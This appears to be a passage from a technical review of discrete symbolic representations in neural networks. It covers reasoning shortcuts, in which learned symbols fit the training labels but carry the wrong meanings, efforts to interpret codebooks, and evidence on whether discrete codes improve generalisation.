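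For natural language, capacity probably matters too. The Wikipedia models with eight and 64 active codes per head used the same training settings, and the one with 64 did clearly better. Many properties of text, such as how positive a review is, also come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that a network can use different codes for different levels, or several codes at once. Both solutions give a person more codes to interpret. Better training could reduce the accuracy lost by using a small set of codes, but there is no evidence yet that it could eliminate the loss for a large language model.

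In most of these experiments, the most readable version was not the most accurate. The state-machine model that Tamkin and colleagues analysed in detail had the fewest active codes and the worst results of the versions they compared. Mack and colleagues ran most of their interpretability tests on a version of the larger parity model with two extra training terms, meant to make its features more distinctive and easier to explain. This version had a loss of 2.842, compared with 2.808 without the extra terms. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 26.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.1 per cent for the plain parity model and 29.3 per cent for the ordinary transformer. NeSyFOLD's rules were also slightly less accurate than the network they came from.

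Discretisation lowers accuracy except on tasks that require few distinctions or follow a known rule. On handwritten digits, a knowledge tree with 128 and 32 symbols in its lower levels did as well as any larger tree in 16 dimensions. Embed2Sym computed long sums far more accurately than a neural network could, because its discrete digits let the designers apply the exact rule of addition.

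## Whether the symbols mean what people read into them

Embed2Sym's rule of addition works only if the cluster that stands for 4 contains images of fours. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards codes that lower the network's error, whether or not people can easily name them. If a code for half an ear and some of the wall behind it lowers the error more than a code for a whole ear, the codebook will probably contain the half ear and the wall.

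People can be wrong about a symbol in several ways, which need different tests:

- Consistency: does the same thing always produce the same symbol, and does the symbol appear only with that thing?
- Causal role: does replacing the symbol change the model's output as expected?
- Naming: does the name a person gives the symbol predict when it will appear in new inputs, and what it will do there?

*The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations* (Lorello and Lippi, 2023) divides consistency into two properties. A representation is non-ambiguous if different things never share a symbol, and pure if each thing has as few symbols as possible, ideally one. A NeSyFOLD filter that responds to both beds and sofas is ambiguous. Latplan's codes are impure when two photographs of the same board get the codes 0110 and 0111. If different things never share a symbol and each thing has exactly one, things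 and symbols match one to one, but every symbol could still have the wrong name.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in models that apply a known rule to learned symbols. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning symbols that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts. More training of the same kind can't remove a shortcut, because the loss is already as low as it can go.

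Suppose a model sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. It learns from the outputs alone, and it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The table shows what happens when someone reuses its symbols for a different rule, "and", which gives 1 only if both digits are 1.

| True digits | Learned symbols | Exclusive-or, true / learned | "And", true / learned |
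|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The model gets every exclusive-or right but gets "and" wrong for (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its symbols are consistent and fully determine the output. Only their names are wrong, and no accuracy test on the original task can detect that.

The same thing can happen with a safety rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. If engineers then reuse its symbols in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. In their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, revised August 2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that shortcuts also undermine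 formal verification. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on, but the proof is of little use if the symbol stays off when a pedestrian is there.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts in an input, β the rule that turns concepts into a label, and α a function that gives the model's symbols for each g. A model with symbols α(g) gets every training label right if

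β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct function, α(g) = g, always satisfies this condition, and any other function that does is a shortcut. The count assumes that the input fully determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label. It covers only models that always give the same symbols to the same concepts.

In the exclusive-or task, each of the four inputs has two pairs of symbols that give the right label, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions, 15 of them shortcuts. Restrictions on the model reduce the number:

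- If different inputs must get different symbols, 4 functions remain.
- If each symbol can depend only on its own image, 2 remain: the correct one and the swap.
- If, in addition, someone labels a single digit in a single image, only the correct one remains.

A reconstruction loss promotes the first restriction, because a decoder can't rebuild two different inputs from the same symbols. It therefore helps keep symbols distinct, but it can't rule out the swap. This also applies to a VQ-VAE, which is trained mainly through reconstruction.

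The number of functions that fit the training data depends on the rule, the range of the data, the loss and the architecture. The overview by Marconato and colleagues illustrates the role of data with a model that learns addition from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If one network reads all the digits, there are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 functions fit. A third example, 4 + 2 = 6, reduces the number to six, and a fourth, 2 + 2 = 4, leaves only the correct function.

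Training on every possible input may not be enough to give symbols their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues trained models this way on the exclusive-or of three bits. They examined 30 nearly perfect models of each of three types: DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rule; and Logic Tensor Networks, which turn the rule into degrees of truth. All of them had learned shortcuts. On the addition of two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the training data, between 83 and 100 per cent had. When the researchers made each symbol depend only on its own input, none of the models learned shortcuts on either task.

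The success on three bits is partly due to the task. If one network reads all three bits, swapping 0 and 1 changes all three symbols and reverses their exclusive-or, so the swap is detectable. With two bits, the changes cancel out, so using one network for both would not prevent the swap.

### Remedies and their cost

Restricting each symbol to its own input also fails when the training data leave out many combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained models with this restriction to add digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight of even digits and eight of odd digits. A model can then read 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, for example, since both pairs add up to 12. The researchers tested three remedies, alone and in combination: a reconstruction loss, an entropy loss that encourages the model to use all ten digits equally often, and direct labels for some of the symbols.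 The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, first for the sums and then for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Symbol labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
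| Entropy and symbol labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the models got most sums right while misreading nearly every digit. Random guessing would have scored much higher than 0.1 on the digits, so the models had learned to swap digits systematically. No single remedy fixed the problem, and reconstruction made two models less accurate on the sums. Combining entropy with symbol labels worked well for two of the three types of model. Marconato and Teso had already discussed the limits of reconstruction and symbol labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023).

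Training on a second task with the same symbols was more effective. Models that learned only sums from a small set of digit pairs scored zero on the digits, and models that learned only products scored between 38 and 78. Models that learned both scored at least 98. This method requires finding a second task that depends on the same concepts and rules out the remaining shortcuts.

Learning the intended concepts is harder on real data. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for actions and only 39.4 for concepts. With labels, the concept score rose to 60.5, but the action score fell to 68.2. The symbols for left turns remained wrong because many images lacked the right labels. Another model, which also learned from concept labels but replaced the rules with a linear layer, scored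 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for concepts. The drop in the action score is therefore not inevitable, although a linear layer can't guarantee that the actions obey the traffic rules.

A model could also indicate which of its symbols are uncertain, so that a user would at least know which names not to trust. In the two-digit example, it could give equal probability to the correct symbols and the swapped ones. For (1, 1), it would then split its probability between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the exclusive-or is 0 in both cases. Marconato and colleagues prove that such mixtures fit the labels as well as the pure solutions do. DeepProbLog can't represent this mixture because it predicts each symbol independently. If each of two independent symbols is 1 with a probability of one half, all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is right only half the time. The later overview discusses ensembles,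 which combine several models, as one way to represent this uncertainty.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) made testing easier by introducing tasks for measuring shortcuts and comparing remedies. But finding effective remedies that don't need many labels is still an open problem, according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues.

### Codes in a game-playing agent

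Reasoning shortcuts arise when a rule names the symbols in advance. Most codebooks have no such rule, so researchers have to find out what the codes stand for, if anything. In a bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu (2025) tried this with IRIS, an agent that learns to play Atari games inside its own simulation of them. A VQ-VAE turns each frame into 16 codes from a codebook of 512. A transformer predicts the codes of the next frame, and a decoder turns them into a picture.

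Lu hypothesized that each attribute of an object, such as the ball's position, depends on a fixed subset of the 16 places in the grid of codes. If so, a planner could read the attribute from those places. Lu trained agents on four games, recorded 100 episodes of each, and took the objects' true positions from the game's memory.

For one method, Lu selected frames that differed in only one attribute, grouped similar codes into clusters, and counted how often the code at each place changed clusters. For the other, Lu trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the attribute from the 16 codes. Lu then shuffled the codes at one place across frames and measured how much the predictions worsened. The table lists the places, numbered 0 to 15, that each method identified. The last column comes from random forests trained only on the frames selected for the clustering method.

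| Game and attribute | Clustering | Random forest, all frames | Random forest, selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball | 12–15 | 8 | 8 |
| ChopperCommand, player | 1–5 | 0 | 9 |
| DemonAttack, player | 1, 4–7, 11, 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Pong, player | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 3, 7 | 1 |
| Pong, opponent | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12, 13 | 12 | 8 |

The methods agreed to some extent only on Pong. If the numbers run row by row through the four-by-four grid, places 3, 7, 11 and 15 form the right-hand column, where the player's paddle moves up and down. These codes may simply describe that part of the picture. Lu considers the random forests more reliable, but when the frames changed, they identified different places in four of the five cases.

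Both methods have weaknesses that could explain the disagreement. Lu chose the clustering algorithms partly by eye. Shrinking the frames also blurred small objects, so a code could change because the ball looked slightly different, not because it had moved. The random forests measure prediction, which can succeed through a correlation. In Breakout, place 8 was the most important for both the paddle and the ball, perhaps because a good player keeps the paddle near the ball. Lu notes that a direct test of the hypothesis would train predictors on only a few of the places.

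Lu's experiments with single codes are more informative. Putting code 191 in place 8 of a Breakout frame's 16 codes changed the picture around both the paddle and the ball, and where it changed depended on the other 15 codes. Moving one object usually required changing several codes. Even 16 codes that never occurred in the recorded games produced a plausible Breakout screen. Lu concludes that the decoder supplies most of the picture and the codes make small adjustments to it.

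The codes therefore affect the picture, but a person could not give code 191 a name like "ball on the left" and expect it to hold in the next frame. The codes were still useful, since Lu's agents scored higher than the published IRIS results in two of the games and only somewhat lower in the other two. Lu advises against using a standard VQ-VAE to find objects and suggests methods that assign each object its own vector.

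### Eight codes for five actions

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, looked for meaningful codes in V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the latent vectors of hidden parts of a video. Liu left the model unchanged and trained a small quantiser with eight codes on its vectors from 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. Each video produced 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames.

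Liu compared three pairs of actions, representing each video by its most common code. Liu chose archery and bowling for their different grips, kite flying and high jumping for their different object shapes, and marching and archery for their different rhythms. Code 5 was the most common code for all five actions, representing nearly all archery and high-jump videos, about 90 per cent of bowling and kite videos, and about 70 per cent of marching videos. Liu reports statistically significant differences for all three pairs, with p-values of 0.000119 for the first two and below 10⁻¹⁰ for marching and archery.

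These p-values greatly overstate the evidence. With about ten videos for each action, 10 per cent is one video. A standard chi-squared test gives the published value of 0.000119 if each of ten videos per action counts 16 times, once for each frame in its clip. If each video counts once, archery and bowling differ by one video, which could easily be chance. Marching and archery differ by three, which gives a p-value of about 0.17. Liu acknowledges that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos, but maintains that the qualitative conclusions hold.

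Archery took place outdoors and bowling indoors, so a code that differed between the two actions might reflect the lighting or the background instead of the grip. Liu accepts this and claims only that the codes distinguish the actions, not that they represent the physical properties.

Liu interprets the dominance of code 5 as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents all five actions through shared physics, such as gravity and the way bodies move, but the results don't require that explanation. The 75,264 vectors were spread almost evenly over the five codes in use, so each video probably contained a mixture of codes, and keeping only the most common one discarded most of the information. The quantiser also has its own trainable layer, and the only loss that Liu describes for it rewards moving vectors close to codes. The layer can do this by making different vectors more alike, so some of the similarity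 between actions may come from the quantiser. A better test would compare the full mixture of codes in each video, using many more videos.

V-JEPA 2 also never computes with these codes. Even a code that tracked marching perfectly would show only that the vectors contain the information, not that the model uses it.

### Helping people inspect and name symbols

If training doesn't produce symbols with reliable names, people could inspect the symbols and correct them. The Neural Concept Binder, which Stammer and colleagues presented in 2024, supports this for images of objects. It separates each image into objects and describes each object by several factors, which may correspond to properties such as shape or colour. It then clusters these descriptions and uses the clusters as discrete symbols. A user can look at examples from a cluster and revise clusters that make no sense, and another AI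 model can also give feedback. Stammer and colleagues evaluated the symbols on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. Solving these puzzles shows that the symbols support reasoning but doesn't measure whether a person who has inspected a cluster can predict which new objects will be assigned to it.

Another approach is to show where in an image each symbol comes from. In *Extracting Symbolic Sequences from Visual Representations via Self-Supervised Learning*, Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz (2025) trained one network to describe an image in up to eight symbols, and a second to reproduce a frozen vision model's representation of the image from those symbols. For each symbol, a person can view the first network's attention weights as a map of the image regions that network draws on.

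On small photographs of ten kinds of object, a linear classifier using the symbols reached at most 53 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for the frozen model's continuous vectors and 31 per cent for the best VQ-VAE. For birds, some symbols often corresponded to particular parts of the body. For ships, the patterns were less clear, and shared symbols often fell on the background, so a name chosen by looking only at birds could be badly wrong for ships. The most readable symbols were again not the most informative, since the version with the clearest maps reached at most 33 per cent accuracy.

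Martinez Pozos and Meza Ruiz relied on their own judgement of the attention maps and do not report testing whether other people could use them. An attention map shows where a symbol came from but not what it represents. If a symbol's map covers a bird's wing, the symbol could stand for wings, for feathers or for the colour brown. Researchers could test whether it stands for the colour by changing the colour of the wing and checking whether the symbol stays the same.

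Santhirasekaram and colleagues planned to have domain experts name the knowledge tree's symbols. How well the names fit would depend on which images the experts looked at. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest x-rays show an enlarged heart, and a symbol appears in 60 of those 100 and in five of the other 900. A radiologist who looks only at the 65 x-rays with the symbol will find an enlarged heart in 60 of them (92 per cent) and may reasonably name the symbol "enlarged heart". But the symbol is absent from 40 of the 100 x-rays that show an enlarged heart, so its absence is poor evidence that a heart is normal. To discover this, the radiologist also has to look at x-rays without the symbol.

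Direct tests with people are rare. In their word-cloud study, Garg and colleagues measured whether codes convey a model's prediction, but not whether a code's name holds on new inputs. To test the names, researchers could ask one group of experts to name the symbols and a second group to predict, from the names alone, which symbols will appear in new images. Some of these images should come from a different source, such as another hospital. The second group could also predict how the output will change when researchers swap one symbol for another, as Tamkin and colleagues did with the codes in their language models.

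Experts may have less work when a solver has used a known rule to exclude most wrong meanings, as in Embed2Sym. In the two-digit exclusive-or task, if each symbol is consistent and depends only on its own image, the only wrong meaning left is the one that swaps 0 and 1, and a person can check for that by looking at a single image.

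## Whether discrete symbols improve generalisation

Even symbols with the right meanings may not help a model handle inputs unlike its training data. Many researchers expect them to help. Santhirasekaram and colleagues, for example, hoped that a stand-alone knowledge tree would generalise better. Their noise tests are not evidence for this, because a tree could give the same explanation for every noisy copy of a photograph and still misclassify a drawing.

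There are two main arguments that discrete symbols should improve generalisation. The error-correction argument is that rounding to a code removes small errors before they build up. The recombination argument is that a model storing properties as separate symbols can combine them in ways that were not in its training data.

### What each argument predicts

Suppose a model computes in steps, its codes lie 1 apart on a line, and each step adds an error of 0.1. If all the errors point the same way, a continuous model is off by 2.0, or two codes, after 20 steps. A model that rounds to the nearest code after every step removes each error, so the errors don't accumulate.

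This example is a worst case for the continuous model, because errors in random directions would partly cancel, and the typical drift after 20 steps would be 0.1 × √20, or about 0.45. Rounding works only while each error stays below half the distance between codes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, they almost never exceed that limit. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the error exceeds it in about 4.6 per cent of steps, and the chance of at least one wrong code in 20 steps is 61 per cent. Further rounding can't correct a wrong code, because the wrong code is also a valid one.

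If codes help by correcting errors, their advantage should grow with the number of steps and disappear in tasks that take only one. It should also be limited to quantities with discrete values, such as digits, because rounding a continuous quantity, such as the speed of a ball, would add an error at every step.

Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, explain recombination with an object that varies in colour and shape. If there are c colours and s shapes, a codebook with one code per object needs c × s codes, while separate codebooks for colour and shape need c + s in total. With five colours and five shapes, one code per object takes 25 codes and separate codebooks take 10. With four properties of ten values each, the totals are 10,000 and 40. A model with separate codebooks can represent a blue cube after seeing only blue balls and red cubes, whereas a model with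 one code per object would need a new code.

If this argument is right, discrete codes should improve results on new combinations of familiar values, but not help with a colour that never appeared in training. The benefit also depends on what the codes stand for. An ordinary VQ-VAE's codes describe image patches, so the model can put familiar patches in new places but can't combine one object's colour with another's shape. A continuous vector with one coordinate for colour and another for shape could also represent the blue cube, so to show that discreteness helps, researchers have to compare the codes with a continuous model that separates the same properties.

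### Discrete messages between parts of a network

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, quantised only the messages that parts of a network send to each other. They tested this in transformers, recurrent networks divided into modules, and graph neural networks, in which each node represents an object and the edges carry information between objects. The method cuts each message into G segments and replaces each with the nearest of L codes from a codebook shared by all parts of the network. This allows L^G different messages.

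The paper supports the method with two theorems. They limit the gap between the average of a function over n examples and its true average, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

with codes: α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

without codes: α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ςR/√n

Here α is the largest magnitude the function can reach, m is the number of coordinates in a message, R is the maximum length of a message, and ς reflects how quickly the function changes with the message. The version with codes lacks the last term because a small disturbance that stays within one cell doesn't change the message.

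Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorems with 15 segments, 30 codes and about 100,000 coordinates. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and α = 1, the limit is about 0.05 with codes and more than 7 without them. But a function that stays between −1 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 2, so the second limit doesn't show whether the continuous network generalises well or badly.

The first limit also assumes that the codebook is fixed in advance, and it covers only one combination of codes at a time. Another theorem in the paper allows the codebook to be learned, but replaces G ln L with a term that grows with L^G, which is about 10²² in this example. Both theorems assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs, so neither covers out-of-distribution generalisation.

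One experiment tested whether discrete symbols improve generalisation by having transformers answer questions about pictures of coloured shapes. The table gives the percentage they answered correctly.

| Question type | No codes | 1 segment | 8 segments | 16 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.75 | 98.50 | 98.75 | 98.00 |
| Relation between two objects | 76.00 | 80.50 | 88.00 | 84.00 |
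| Relation among three objects | 57.25 | 58.50 | 62.67 | 61.33 |

The codes helped mainly with relations, which require the transformer to combine information about several objects. However, the test images were not deliberately made different from the training images, so the experiment only shows better accuracy on images like those used in training.

Other experiments tested networks on data that differed from their training data. Graph networks trained on scenes with five objects had to predict movements in scenes with two or three, and networks trained on three colliding balls were tested on balls of other sizes. Recurrent networks learned to add a sequence of numbers and hold the sum through a run of meaningless tokens, and were then tested on longer runs. Discrete messages improved the results in all three cases. The addition task comes closest to testing the error-correction argument,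 because a longer run gives errors more time to accumulate.

Liu and colleagues also predicted movement in eight Atari games, with test data that began at a different frame. The average score was higher with codes in every game, rising from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong and from 0.20 to 0.29 in Alien. They describe the improvement as significant in six games and marginal in the other two, but their p-values are below 0.05 in only five. The p-value for Boxing is 0.69, which is no evidence of a difference. A strict correction for testing eight games would leave three significant results.

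Both versions of each network had the same architecture, so the size of the rest of the network doesn't explain why the versions with codes performed better. But Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which communication mattered and its content could be described in discrete terms. The results therefore show that codes can help in such tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

The position of the codebook mattered too. In the addition task, quantising the inputs or the updates to the recurrent state worked better than using no codes but much worse than quantising the messages. In the graph networks, quantising the state of each edge instead of the combined message gave significantly worse results, which varied widely between runs.

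A codebook also limits how much information a message can carry, which might help by itself. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) lists several proposed reasons why limited communication could improve generalisation, including that real events often depend on only a few variables and that specialised modules may need fewer examples. A continuous channel with shorter vectors or added noise could have the same benefits. The paper reports better performance when a network adjusts the number of codes and the size of the codebook than when both are fixed, so the amount of information evidently matters.

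### Discrete states in a long computation

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested error correction more directly. Its models had to find every value in a set of linked equations using arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. For example, if a = 20, b = 2 and d = 8, then c = a + b = 22, and c × d = 176, which leaves a remainder of 15.

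The training problems had up to 32 variables and the test problems up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every value was right, which magnifies small differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that got 99 per cent of values right would solve 72 per cent of problems with 32 variables but only 28 per cent of those with 128.

The main model is a transformer block that runs repeatedly on its own output, with more repetitions for longer chains of equations. After each repetition, the training loss compares the model's values with the true values for all variables it should have computed by then. In the discrete version, the model also converts each token's vector into four symbols: the type of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It picks the most likely option for each, then turns the four symbols back into a vector for the next repetition.

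| Model | States between steps | Training on intermediate steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Continuous | No | Failed beyond small problems, even within the training range |
| Chain of thought | Written tokens | Yes | Good up to about 40 variables |
| Continuous latent states | Continuous | Yes | Better than chain of thought, with a slow decline on larger problems |
| Discrete latent states | Symbols | Yes | Significantly better than continuous states |
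| Discrete latent states with self-correction | Symbols | Yes | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

The comparison between continuous and discrete latent states comes closest to isolating the effect of discreteness, because both models repeat a block and learn from the same intermediate values. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the continuous model's slow decline to noise that accumulates with each repetition. Larger problems need more repetitions, so this explanation fits the prediction that discrete codes should help more in longer computations.

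Some of the gain may have another cause. Discrete states made training more efficient by allowing the model to be given the correct symbols at the start of each repetition. Altabaa and colleagues also report the best configuration of each method after a search, so the two models may not be exactly the same size.

The chain-of-thought models show that discrete states alone do not ensure generalisation. They write out their calculations as discrete tokens, yet they failed on problems only slightly larger than those in training. Some copied the equations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Writing out a wrong number does not correct it, because a wrong number is still a valid token.

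Altabaa and colleagues addressed this weakness with self-correction. During training, they occasionally replaced some of the model's values with wrong ones, so that it learned to detect and repair them in the next repetition. The best self-correcting model had four layers and vectors of 384 numbers, while the best discrete model without self-correction had two layers and vectors of 256. Assuming standard proportions, the larger block has about 4.5 times as many weights. Size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the researchers also tried other depths for the simpler model and still selected two layers. In the best of several runs with different random seeds, that simpler model solved 99.98 per cent of the out-of-distribution problems.

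The model still computes with continuous vectors between the points where it produces symbols. Altabaa and colleagues found that some attention heads copy the names of the variables in an equation, others fetch their values, and an MLP block adds the values using waves that repeat every 23 units. They needed interventions and a frequency analysis to discover this, because the symbols show the intermediate values but not the rule that produces them.

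This is good evidence for error correction under favourable conditions. The researchers defined the symbols and supplied the correct values during training, and a remainder modulo 23 has exactly 23 possible values. A learned codebook has none of these advantages. Its codes may divide the inputs in the wrong places, and symbols with the wrong meanings can fail when a task combines them differently.

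### Separate symbols for separate properties

Recombination requires a model to store properties such as colour and shape separately, which researchers call disentanglement. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, tried to achieve this without telling the model what the properties are. This is difficult because many sets of variables can describe the same images equally well, and it is impossible to tell from the images alone which set people would choose.

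Hsu and colleagues' method gives each latent coordinate its own short list of learned numbers and rounds the coordinate to the nearest one. Two coordinates with five numbers each allow 25 combinations. Moving one of these numbers during training shifts five combinations, whereas moving one vector in an ordinary codebook of 25 vectors changes only one code. Sharing numbers across combinations therefore encourages the decoder to give each number the same meaning wherever it occurs. They also used unusually strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and favours simple solutions. When they removed either the quantisation or the weight decay, the model no longer separated the properties well.

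One of their scores, modularity, measures whether each coordinate carries information about only one property. For a single coordinate it is

(largest share − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of properties and the largest share is the part of the coordinate's information that concerns its main property. With two properties, a coordinate with 80 per cent of its information about colour and 20 per cent about shape scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the quantised autoencoder scored 0.99 on average. It did worse on compactness, which measures whether each property is confined to few coordinates, with 0.53 against 0.62 for a continuous model.

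*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) found that, on the same dataset, rounding single numbers gave a better balance between accurate reconstruction and disentanglement than quantising vectors. An extra training term that pushes the coordinates to be independent of each other improved disentanglement further.

High disentanglement scores make recombination more plausible but don't demonstrate it, because they measure how a model organises images from the same distribution as its training data. A direct test would remove every blue cube from the training images and check whether the model represents and rebuilds blue cubes correctly. The encoder might fail to recognise the combination, or the decoder might draw it badly, even if the codebooks contain symbols for both "blue" and "cube".

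Wu and colleagues tested their symbols on out-of-distribution tasks. Their model divides a scene into objects, then divides each object's vector into blocks. Each block has its own codebook, which all the objects share, so one block can specialise in colour and another in shape. A transformer then learns to predict the codes one at a time and can generate new scenes property by property.

They compared the model with a VQ-VAE that encodes patches and with SysBinder, which also divides objects into properties but keeps them continuous. They report evidence that the model generalises better than both. The advantage over the VQ-VAE could come entirely from separating objects and properties. SysBinder separates them too, so that comparison comes closer to testing whether discreteness adds anything to recombination. However, all the scenes were computer-generated and contained objects with a few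 clearly defined properties. In photographs, it is often unclear where one object ends or which properties to separate.

A model that can represent new combinations won't necessarily produce them. If the training scenes contain no blue cubes, a transformer that learns to imitate those scenes may give the code for "blue" a very low probability once it has generated the code for "cube".

### Discretising only part of a representation

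Some newer models use discrete codes for only part of their representation. *Discrete JEPA* (2025) extends a type of model that learns by predicting latent vectors instead of reconstructing images. It quantises the tokens that summarise an image's content, while the vectors for individual patches stay continuous during training. It is intended for symbolic reasoning and planning over many steps, where errors can build up. This division could keep gradual variation, such as shading, out of the codebook. To isolate the effect of the codes, researchers would have to compare the model with a version whose summary tokens are also continuous.

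*Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to obtain symbols without an explicit rounding step. An attractor is a state towards which a system moves by itself, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. All the starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin, which acts as a cell in a codebook. The system stays continuous and corrects errors gradually. If each update halves the distance to the attractor, an error of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.009 after five updates.

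In an early workshop version, Nam and colleagues imposed a structure on the symbols and found that this could make the continuous representations compositional, meaning built from reusable parts. In a 2024 revision, they describe a model that learns such symbols without labels or predefined building blocks. This work explains how symbols might form in a continuous system, but its main claims don't concern accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

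### Discreteness or the form of the code

In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) examined whether the benefits of codes come from discreteness at all. They studied agents in small grid worlds, where the agents may have to pass through a gap in a wall or fetch a key to open a door. They first trained world models, which predict what happens after each action, on a million transitions from random movement. They then measured how closely the predictions matched reality over 30 steps.

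In the harder worlds, models that used codes were more accurate than models that used continuous vectors, which had trouble with events that were rare in the training data, such as picking up the key. But when the researchers made the world models large enough, they could no longer distinguish the two methods. Codes therefore helped small models learn more, but a larger continuous model could do the same things.

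Meyer and colleagues then gave world models the same codes in two forms. A VQ-VAE had 64 codes, each a vector of 64 numbers. One world model received these vectors, while the other received one-hot vectors, which contain a 1 in the position of the chosen code and 0 everywhere else. Both forms carry the same information and are equally discrete, but the world model that received one-hot vectors was far more accurate. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from the sparse, binary form of the code.

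One-hot vectors make it easy for the next network to learn a separate response to each code. With ready-made vectors, the network initially responds similarly to codes that lie close together, even if they require different predictions. Error correction may also have helped, because a model that predicts one of 64 options can return an exact code at every step, while a model that predicts 64 continuous numbers can land between codes unless its output is rounded. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rounding the second model's predictions to the nearest code after each step.

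Meyer and colleagues trained agents in worlds whose layout changed at intervals, with the same objects and walls moved to new places. The table gives the average reward per layout with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The end-to-end agent learned its representation only from rewards, while the others used separately trained autoencoders.

| Representation | Wall with a gap | Door and key |
|---|---|---|
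| End-to-end | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Dense continuous | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| Discrete, one-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

The sparse continuous representation closed 66 per cent of the gap between dense continuous vectors and codes in the first world and 36 per cent in the second. Sparsity appears to account for part of the codes' advantage. The rest could come from discreteness, the binary form or some other difference between the autoencoders. Reconstruction error also rose less for the VQ-VAE than for the continuous autoencoders after each change of layout. This supports the recombination argument, although a world made of grid squares suits codes unusually well.

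The agents in this experiment also had time to learn a representation before they began to learn from rewards. In an earlier test with a fixed layout, where the agents did not have this time, the VQ-VAE agents did worse than the agents with continuous autoencoders because the VQ-VAE learned more slowly. Codes would therefore be most useful to an agent that keeps learning long enough to make up for this slower start.

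### Equal capacity and realistic data

Two models can have equal capacity in the sense that they have the same number of weights, or that they pass the same amount of information between their parts. Liu and colleagues matched the architecture, and codes still improved results in most of their tasks. But quantised messages carry much less information than continuous ones, so the gains could come from passing less information. In their one-hot test, Meyer and colleagues compared discrete codes that carried the same information in different forms, and the form made a large difference.

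The advantage that Altabaa and colleagues found for discrete states is harder to attribute to a narrow channel, because the continuous model did worse mainly on problems that required more steps than the training problems. But a continuous model trained with added noise might learn to correct its own errors, as the attractor models do. Comparing such a model with the discrete one would show whether the symbols themselves are necessary.

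Recombination doesn't always require a codebook either. Llama 3 70B applies patterns to random words without one, and Li and Webb's small transformers learned to do something similar when their training data were varied enough. Varied data may therefore provide some of the benefit people expect from discrete symbols.

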